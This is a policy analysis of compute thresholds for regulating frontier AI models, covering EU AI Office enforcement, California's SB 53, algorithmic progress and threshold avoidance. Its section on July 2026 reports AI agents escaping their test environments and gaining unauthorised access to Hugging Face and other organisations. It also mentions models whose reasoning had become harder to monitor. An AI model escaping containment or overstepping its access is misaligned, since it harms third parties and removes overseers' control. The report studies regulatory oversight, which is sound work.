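| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No | No |

The relative rule covers three of the five models at first. After the growth, it covers two of them and the new record-holder, so the group again has three members, while the EU's threshold covers five of the six. Another fivefold increase would raise the relative threshold to 1.25 × 10^27, and the rule would no longer cover either Grok model.

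#### Why the forecast is steady

The steadiness depends on how many developers can afford to train near the record. Kumar and Manning found that the compute spent on all models up to a given size has risen roughly in proportion to that size. A simplified version of their calculation follows from this:

new models within a factor of ten of the largest ≈ 2.3 / (largest run's share of the year's training compute)

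The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The total amount of compute does not appear in the formula, so growth alone leaves the count unchanged. The count does depend on the largest run's share, which the paper assumes is mostly between 5% and 50%. The midpoint, near 16%, gives about 14 models, while a share of 50% gives about five and a share of 5% gives 46. If many more companies start training at the frontier, a relative threshold will also cover more models.

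Past counts varied more than the median forecast does. Kumar and Manning counted 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their estimate for 2024 is 31. They take GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as that year's largest run, which is smaller than the 5 × 10^25 FLOP they give for Google's Gemini Ultra a year earlier. When the largest run stops growing, other developers can catch up and the covered group expands. For 2025 to 2028 the paper's 90% range is about 6 to 35 models a year, so an agency with staff for 15 could face twice as many.

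### Covering only the top k

A top-k definition directly sets the number of covered models. If k is 15, the rule covers the 15 models with the most compute, or with the best scores on some other measure, whatever their absolute level. An agency could choose k based on its budget. With the 24 staff-years in the earlier examples and 1.5 staff-years per review, it would choose 16. Erben and colleagues list covering the top N models in each assessment period among their objectives for a threshold, and would choose N by studying how many developers are at the frontier.

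Because the list has a fixed number of places, one company's releases can change another company's duties. If the list covers the five largest models and a developer releases five near-identical versions of the largest one, every other developer drops off the list. Ranking model families or developers instead of individual models would prevent this.

#### The list of globally important banks

Bank regulators have used a similar list since 2011. Each year the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, names the banks whose failure could do most damage to the world's financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, designed the scoring. It covers five equally weighted categories:

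- size;
- links to other financial institutions;
- how hard the bank's services would be to replace;
- complexity;
- business across borders.

In each category, a bank's score is roughly its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. A bank whose share averages at least 1.3% across the categories goes on the list, and supervisors can use their judgement to add others.

The rule measures shares, so it has much the same effect as a top-k definition, although it does not fix the number of banks. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, all the scores would stay the same. The list had between 28 and 30 banks every year from 2011 to 2024. An AI law could copy this by covering any developer responsible for more than a certain share of the industry's training compute.

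Banks on the list must hold extra capital, and those with higher scores must hold more. This gives them a reason to look smaller on the day they are measured. Scores have relied on year-end figures, and banks have cut back some kinds of trading in December and resumed it in January. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. An AI developer could similarly delay the last part of a training run until after a ranking date. Averaging would not prevent this, but the agency could rank developers by planned compute as well as compute already used.

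A bank can also leave the list by shrinking permanently, which supervisors may welcome because its failure would then do less harm. A developer that trained a smaller model to stay off an AI list would reduce the danger only if that model's dangerous capabilities were also weaker.

### Planning without knowing the cut-off

A developer that plans a training run under a fixed threshold can work out its duties from its own records. Under a relative threshold it also needs to know the size of other companies' runs. Erben and colleagues warn that this could make planning difficult.

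A threshold tied to the largest training run to date can only rise, so a model expected to be below it when training starts will still be below it at the end, provided the developer sticks to its plan. A model expected to be above the threshold may end up below it, leaving the developer prepared for duties it no longer has. A list of the top k models released each year is harder to predict, because a developer that expects to come eighteenth could come fifteenth if three rivals postpone their releases.

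The regulator can remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a compute threshold for each period and applying the one in force when training begins. A top-k rule could work the same way if the regulator estimated in advance which threshold would cover about k models. It would then have to accept that the number covered would vary, for example from 12 in some years to 19 in others.

The bank rules deal with the problem by giving a newly listed bank about 14 months' notice before the extra capital requirement applies. This suits banks, whose size changes slowly, but many AI models would have a successor before the notice period ended. A long notice period would work better for duties on the developer, such as setting up a safety team, than for tests of a particular model.

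### Rankings that depend on secret figures

Large banks must publish the figures behind their scores, and the Basel Committee publishes the totals, so a bank can calculate its own result. AI developers seldom disclose training compute, so Grok 4 may not be the model trained with the most compute. If somebody has already trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the second set of answers in the table is correct today and Claude Opus 4 is outside the group.

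Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers might also disclose information strategically to influence the threshold. A company that announced a training run five times larger than the previous record would raise the threshold and exempt some of its own older models. If it instead concealed a record run, the threshold would stay low, leaving smaller rivals with duties they might otherwise have avoided.

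Confidential reporting would reduce the problem. The AI Office already receives compute estimates for models above 10^25 FLOP, though it might never learn of a record run for a model that stays off the EU market. Publishing a threshold known to be a tenth of the largest run would also reveal that run's confidential size, but rounding the threshold would hide the exact figure. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold instead on the overall growth trend among frontier models, which would limit any one company's influence and keep a single unusual run from moving the threshold.

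### Models that leave the group

Risk can change even when the caseload stays steady. In the worked example, Claude Opus 4 is as dangerous on the day it leaves the group as it was the day before. Many models would be in the same position. Kumar and Manning expect three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, which would put a one-tenth threshold above 10^27. They expect 27 models above 10^27, so at least 138 of the 165 models above the EU's present threshold would be outside the group.

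One reply is that, as Erben and colleagues point out, a once risky model may become less so as society builds up its defences, sometimes with the help of newer AI. That is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use a better model to find and repair the flaws that an older one could exploit. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating software. In either case, officials would have to check that the defences were in place, and a threshold that rises automatically does not require them to.

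Whether the objection is decisive depends on the purpose of the covered group. Erben and colleagues ask whether the aim is to learn "what is coming down the pipeline" or to cover every model at a particular level of capability. A relative threshold suits the first aim, since officials know least about the newest and largest models. It doesn't suit the second, because it rises as training runs grow, while covering every model at a given capability would require the threshold to fall as algorithms improved. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would also cover many old models. They would rely on other regulatory tools for capabilities that have spread.

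Another weakness of a top-k rule is that it covers k models a year whether three or 40 warrant close review. A fixed minimum level excludes models too small to matter, even if they rank in the top k, but it does not help when more than k models warrant review. Covering them all would require more reviewers or a larger k.

A law can also use a fixed minimum to keep some duties in place for models that leave the top group. Every model above 10^25 FLOP might remain subject to incident reporting and security requirements, while only those above a relative threshold would receive a thorough review. Kumar and Manning propose something similar, with lighter burdens for less risky models and more regulatory capacity.

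If the earlier staffing figures still hold in 2028, thorough reviews of 15 new models would take 22.5 of the agency's 24 staff-years. The remaining 1.5 staff-years, or 330 working days, would allow two days for each of the 165 models above the minimum. Thorough reviews of all 48 new models above 10^25 would take 72 staff-years, three times what the agency has.

Two days are enough to read an incident report or compare a model's latest benchmark results with its old ones, but not to test the model for a new danger. If the reports raised concerns, the agency would have to take time from another review. In the EU, the Commission could then designate the model and restore the provider's full duties for it, whatever the model's rank.

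## What regulators have done with a small covered group

A small covered group is useful as triage only if officials examine its members closely. The EU offers the best evidence so far on whether they do, because its AI Office can inspect models itself and the group it covers is still fairly small. Between August 2025 and early December 2026, the office's known work on covered models consisted of talks and letters.

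### A year without powers

The AI Office held compliance dialogues in the year before it could enforce the rules. The European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. The Office planned to continue them at least as intensively after August 2026, and to use its new powers only where dialogue was not enough.

Until then, officials could examine a model only if its developer agreed. KFGO reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access in May 2026, while a spokesman said talks with Anthropic had not reached that point. The Commission had not yet decided who would use OpenAI's offer, and The Decoder lists the candidates as the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission department for digital policy. Anthropic did offer ENISA access to its Mythos model, Agence Europe reports, but ENISA does not supervise models under the AI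 Act.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July, weeks before the AI Office gained its powers, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems.

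Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in a briefing reported by Euronext. This early notice was a modest benefit of a year of dialogue. But it came after the breaches, and there is no public evidence that the talks had exposed the weak containment beforehand.

In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen also mentioned similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

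### From talks to formal questions

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The procedure covers, for example, how providers must give access and how the Commission chooses outside experts.

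The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

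Accounts differ on how many of these companies had to answer questions about safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), citing the news site Euractiv, says the security questions went only to selected developers of the most advanced models, while the letters to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The two accounts are consistent if many companies received basic questions and fewer also received the security questions. In that case, the threshold helped determine which companies received the security questions.

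Those questions concerned protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, what developers did with the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. They also covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. Virkkunen said the office had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

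By October, reporters had identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Constantin reports that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. On 6 November, while still analysing the first replies, it asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its practices in response. Uuk adds that it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

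Virkkunen explained the second round to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their agents are doing (ECO). Even a complete set of reports from the covered group would therefore omit anything the developers had not noticed.

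The AI Office has publicly used only one of its five main powers, the power to demand information. As of mid-October, it had not found an infringement or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Accounts from late November still describe information-gathering and do not mention an evaluation, a corrective order or a fine. The open letter to EU leaders that month urged the Commission to follow its requests with those three steps. The office may have begun an evaluation confidentially, but it has not announced one.

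These accounts also do not cite the list of models with systemic risk that the AI Act requires the Commission to publish. Euractiv had to ask five companies whether they had received the security questions, and none had answered by the time it published its article. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Commission had not published the list.

### Whether the AI Act covers testing

The July breaches raised doubts about whether the office could act on them. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) publicized the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development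 and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such a model to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. It considers the condition met in the Hugging Face breach because the company operates worldwide and the incident affected customers in the EU.

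Scannell's argument seems stronger for an entirely new model, because a developer that loses control of a model has not chosen to supply it to anyone. The Commission has a better case if the escaped model is a new version of one already on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines cover a model's whole lifecycle from pre-training onwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), so the provider's duties might already apply to the version under test, though a court could disagree.

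Some models never reach the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own report attributed "the broadest confirmed role" in the breach to an internal-only research model. The law firm Weil says that the EU AI Act generally does not cover a model used only internally, provided the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to interpret the Act as covering internal use, and the objections to them. The exemption for scientific research is among the hardest objections to resolve.

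This dispute affects the main practical advantage of a compute threshold, which is early notice. If Scannell is right, officials may know about a model for months but have no power over how its developer tests it. The Commission's interpretation would let officials penalise a developer after an escape, but it would give them no firm basis for inspecting the test environment beforehand, because the rule would start to apply only when a model gets out.

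### What California's law would have required

SB 53 applies from the start of training, before any release, and requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use. OpenAI's 2026 models very probably exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, so an internal research model would not be exempt just because nobody outside the company could use it.

The law's definition of a reportable incident is narrower, however. No deaths or injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face breach, nor any damage near the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. On those facts, OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the agents had deceived the company to escape its monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

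| Event at a company above both thresholds | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A released model breaks into another company's systems | Report to the AI Office if the incident is serious | Report only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or involves dangerous deception of the developer |
| An unreleased model does the same during a test | Disputed | Same as for a released model |
| A developer uses a model only internally, without incident | Generally outside the Act | A large developer covers the risk in its regular summaries |

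The public can read developers' safety frameworks and transparency reports, but not the incident reports and summaries of internal risk that developers send to the state. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the published documents whether a developer has told the state everything it should.

American authorities have responded to the incidents, but reports so far do not show that any of them has enforced SB 53. Virkkunen said in November that several states were investigating, but she did not name them or the laws they were using, so it is unclear from her remark whether California's Attorney General has acted. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the breach violated the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the allegation completely without merit. The nonprofit could not have sought SB 53's civil penalty, because only the Attorney General can. The Federal Trade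 Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Axios. Neither the lawsuit nor the federal inquiry requires anyone to count training compute.

### The right companies, but little inspection

Every threshold discussed so far, including a spending test or a short ranking of the largest developers, would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic. Moving the EU's threshold up or down would not have prevented the July breaches. On this evidence, the threshold selected the right developers, and the weakness was in what officials could do once those developers were covered.

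The incidents are less informative about what a threshold misses. Leading companies must report incidents, and journalists watch them closely, so the public is more likely to hear about their failures. The AI Act's Scientific Panel warned in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews article. A small developer's agents could have caused similar harm without anyone tracing it to them. The incidents at independent evaluators point to another gap, because an organisation that only tests other companies' models is not their provider and so lacks a provider's duties.

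The AI Office did not act before the breaches largely because it could not yet compel anyone to change a test environment. Staff numbers explain less of what followed. If the safety unit had 24 staff-years of review time a year, as assumed earlier, it had about eight between early August and early December. Spending two staff-weeks on each of 30 replies would take 1.2 staff-years. Full evaluations of one model, at the length suggested in the EU's code of practice, would take a little over one more. The unit would have had time to evaluate several models, unless its other work took far more than the assumed 40% of its hours.

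A preference for dialogue, legal doubt about testing and a shortage of the right specialists are therefore more likely explanations than a lack of hours. Four months is also a short time for a regulator to impose a penalty. The Commission took almost two years after opening proceedings to fine X under the Digital Services Act. But officials do not have to prove a breach before carrying out an evaluation.

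A less favourable interpretation is that a short list of covered models reassures people without making the models safer. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office is enforcing rules whose key terms providers still partly define. Developers decide, for example, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The paper cites OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, in which the company said that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. That decision may be defensible, but OpenAI made it itself, and coverage under the law did not mean that an official had approved it.

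This counts as false assurance only if it reassured someone. People who follow enforcement show little sign of being reassured, since the open letter urges the Commission to go much further. Members of the public, though, may reasonably assume that officials have tested the most dangerous models when they hear that a law covers them. The evidence from summer 2026 fits the view that the thresholds selected the right models but the AI Office got its powers too late. But the longer the office goes without evaluating a covered model, the less the timing of its powers will explain the lack of scrutiny.

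Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Placing two officials at each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list would use all 24 staff-years of review time, while placing two at each of the four leading companies would use a third of it. If a fixed threshold came to cover 60 developers, the same arrangement would require 120 officials.

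## Capable models trained with less compute than the threshold

Some capable models are below every threshold, although the developers whose agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were above them all. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI used almost four times as much for GPT-4 in 2023, which puts GPT-4, but not Kimi K2.5, above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

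| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |
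| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 are roughly level, although Grok 4's estimated training compute is 86 times higher. A high general score does not prove that a model is dangerous. But an overseer who wanted to examine GPT-4 because of its abilities has at least as good a reason to examine the three models in the table trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

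### Hooker's critique

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), is older than all of these models except GPT-4. Hooker called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters had risen from 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion.

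Hooker led a research group at Cohere, an AI developer, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) restated her argument for policymakers. Cohere has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the paper's comparison with medicine is fair. Doctors can use low birth weight as a threshold because good evidence links it directly to harm, whereas training compute is an imprecise indicator of harm, linked to it only through a model's capabilities.

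Even the large models in these examples were well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reported that Falcon-180B, the open-weight model with the most training compute at the time, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The examples therefore showed that training compute is a poor way to rank smaller models, which is a weaker claim than that the EU's threshold misses important ones. Kimi K2.5 and the other recent open-weight models are better evidence for Hooker's conclusion because they clearly outperform a model above the threshold, although that model is almost three years older.

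Hooker also warned that a threshold set too high would have no practical effect. No released model had reached 10^26 when she wrote, but developers have since passed it, which weakens that criticism. She proposed a threshold that moves with each year's models, along with an index of several risk measures. A moving threshold would keep the covered group small, but if it rose with training compute, it would leave out even more of the efficient models, which the index is more likely to catch.

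### Better algorithms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes improving algorithms as the most widely discussed structural threat to oversight based on compute. Researchers measure this improvement by how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and drops below the EU's threshold of 10^25 early in the third. If it falls sixfold a year, the capability drops below the threshold in about 15 months.

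| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Months until below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 |

Published estimates cover nearly this whole range. Bengio and colleagues give two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

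Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show why the rate is so hard to pin down. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, because models within a family share the same algorithms and data, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant, the natural logarithm of compute must fall by 0.297 / 0.168 each year, which is about a sixfold drop in compute.

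Estimates of k differed so much between the three families that the possible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. A second calculation, based on the models with the best algorithms for their time, gave ninefold, with a range of threefold to 40-fold. Both calculations leave out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model and can need even less compute.

Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing model size and data. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs. This makes models trained on a handful of chips somewhat less worrying, but a model just below 10^25 FLOP is large enough to benefit fully.

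Mixture-of-experts designs save compute too. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. If it had used all of them on the same data, its training would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the quality of its algorithms. But the adjustment requires a reliable estimate of how fast algorithms improve. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP two years after the base date, a twofold yearly improvement gives an effective total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, barely above the EU's threshold. A sixfold yearly improvement gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold.

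The alternative is to keep lowering the threshold. *The Closing Window* argues that this would be necessary once developers could train catastrophically dangerous models below the threshold, and that compute-based oversight would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model. A chip that performs 10^14 operations a second at 40% utilisation does about 1.3 × 10^21 operations in a year. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that now takes 10^26 operations could be trained on that chip in a year after a little over ten years of gains, or after a little over six if efficiency grew sixfold every year. It would take longer if the gains depended on large training runs.

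### Better data, distillation and extra computing per answer

Training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so a developer that can discard 40% of its text without weakening the model saves about 40% of the compute. A planned run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would then take about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the EU's threshold. Hooker cites a large body of research on such savings, such as those from removing duplicates.

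Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that a distilled "student" model can need up to ten times less compute than the "teacher" whose outputs it learned from. The saving varies, and in one experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with only 2.5 times less compute. They also mention Orca, which six people built using the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.

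Suppose a teacher model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its student takes a tenth of that. If the teacher has 400 billion parameters and writes a trillion tokens for the student, generating them adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total is 5.8 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold, unless the teacher's own training also counts. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the AI Act does not address whether it does. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the EU can still classify the student on the basis of benchmarks, but officials would first have to notice it.

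A developer or user can also improve a finished model's performance by using more computation for each answer. The model might reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can improve performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. Beyond that point the gains usually level off, but in mathematics and programming they continue much further, probably because a computer can often check which attempt succeeded.

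If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses a thousand times as much computation costs $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot but would hardly deter someone who needs one working cyberattack. None of this computation counts towards a compute threshold, and a developer that releases a model's weights cannot know how much of it users will buy.

### Specialised models in biology

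Models trained on DNA or protein sequences usually take far less compute than language models, so President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, gave them a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, used about six times that much. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is still roughly 17 times what xTrimoPGLM used, and California's threshold is roughly 170 times.

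None of the regimes compared earlier has a separate threshold for biology. Lowering the general threshold might not help, because a model that only predicts protein structures is probably not a general-purpose model under EU law or a foundation model under California law.

The lower threshold might have led mainly to needless reviews, since Hooker saw no clear sign that the models above it were riskier than earlier ones. It applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Galactica, a general science model, had some ability with biological sequences but would probably not have been covered. Testing what a model can do in biology would avoid disputes over the mixture of its training data, but it would require someone to run the tests.

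### Avoiding the threshold on purpose

All these techniques save money, so developers will use them with or without a law. But a threshold gives developers near it another reason to do so. Pistillo and Villalobos identify four legal gaps and propose a fix for each.

| Technique | Gap | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A law may not count later training | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
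| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | The new model can match a covered one with up to ten times less compute | Cover it whenever its teacher is covered, or make the threshold ten times lower |
| Expanding a trained model with new, untrained parameters | This takes 20–76% less compute than training a large model from scratch | Lower the threshold by a similar proportion |
| More computation per answer | Only training counts | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it to the total |

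The EU and California have since made clear that a developer's own fine-tuning counts toward the compute threshold. The 15% figure comes from a calculation that 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement that Pistillo and Villalobos consider statistically reliable. For companies that modify someone else's model, the EU sets the threshold at a third of the original compute, more than twice as high as 15%.

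The other fixes would add to an agency's workload. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Both figures have surely grown since. A tenfold lower threshold for reused models might have doubled the number of developers to watch. Officials would also need to know how a developer made each model. A developer can hide that it used a teacher, especially if it kept the teacher private or bought the teacher's outputs from another company. Testing a suspicious model's abilities may take less work than reconstructing its history.

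#### How to detect avoidance

Economists can detect this kind of behaviour without proving anyone's intent. In a 2016 study, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen examined French firms, which take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but the French data had more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer from 50 upwards.

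Suppose the smooth trend predicts 100 firms with 49 employees and 96 with 50, but the actual numbers are 160 and 40. The difference is evidence that the law is keeping firms small. The three economists used the size of such distortions to estimate that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

An overseer could plot AI models by training compute and look for a similar bulge just below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's data include at least eight models from mid-2025 to early 2026 with estimates between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, though a developer trying to avoid the threshold would have little reason to stop at half of it. Seven of the eight come from Chinese developers, and American export controls limit their access to advanced chips regardless of EU law. One of those developers, Alibaba, also trained Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

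There is thus no good public evidence yet that AI developers are avoiding the thresholds. Looking for a bulge of models just below the threshold would also be a weak test at present. France has many thousands of firms near the limit and precise counts of their employees, whereas there are only dozens of models near 10^25 FLOP, and estimates of their compute can be wrong by a factor of two, which alone could hide a bulge.

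### How long the largest models stay ahead

Supporters can accept much of this and still defend compute thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. Overseers who examine those models can learn what to expect before models trained with less compute become as capable.

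The evidence from 2025 supports this argument better for the EU's threshold than for California's. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 also scored above Grok 4, the model with the most compute, with less than a seventh of its estimated compute. GPT-5 still used more than six times the EU's threshold, but if the speculative estimate of its compute is right, it was below California's, and SB 53 would not require a transparency report on a model like it.

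The time before cheaper models catch up is harder to measure. The best available guide is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, since many open-weight models have taken less than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. On hacking tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for the models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten through most of 2025. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

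The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The difference may partly reflect the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a public test more easily than to one they have never seen.

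These figures only approximate how long a threshold's advance warning lasts. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for several newer open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, so some of them may have used more than 10^25 FLOP. The warning can also be shorter than the average lag. Qwen3-235B, trained with less than half the compute of the EU's threshold, came within two points of OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index a little over three months after o3's release.

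Officials can do much less once an open-weight model catches up with frontier models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* explains that nobody controls access to such a model and that users can easily bypass its safeguards. AISI warns that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

A full evaluation takes at least 20 business days, or about one month. If an overseer starts on the day a closed model comes out, a lag of four to eight months leaves three to seven months to warn software companies, strengthen defences or require changes from other developers. But the EU's AI Office announced no evaluations in the first four months after it gained its powers, which is as long as the average lag by Epoch AI's measure.

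## Combined risk from many widely used models below the threshold

An efficient model that falls below a compute threshold might be dangerous by itself. Even an unremarkable model can contribute to serious harm when many similar ones are in use, and an official who reviewed such models one at a time could correctly pass them all. The harm may build up from many small errors, or many products may fail at once because they share a base model, training data or a supplier.

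### Small harms that add up

Suppose 40 chatbots have 2 million users each, and every user asks ten questions a year about medicines. If one answer in a million leads to a serious injury, each chatbot causes about 20 injuries a year. A regulator that investigates any chatbot causing more than 100 injuries a year would investigate none of them, although together they cause 800. If all 80 million people used the same chatbot, it would cause all 800 injuries and the regulator would investigate it.

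A threshold based on number of users has the same weakness, because it counts each model's users separately. Röttger and colleagues are concerned mostly with harms subtler than injuries, such as a model repeating gender stereotypes in stories or favouring one side whenever someone asks about a political issue. They consider these harms less severe than those feared from the most capable models, but almost certainly happening already. Ordinary use causes them, so training a model to refuse malicious requests does not help. Their study leaves out models used in infrastructure, healthcare and finance, where a model with few users could do a lot of damage.

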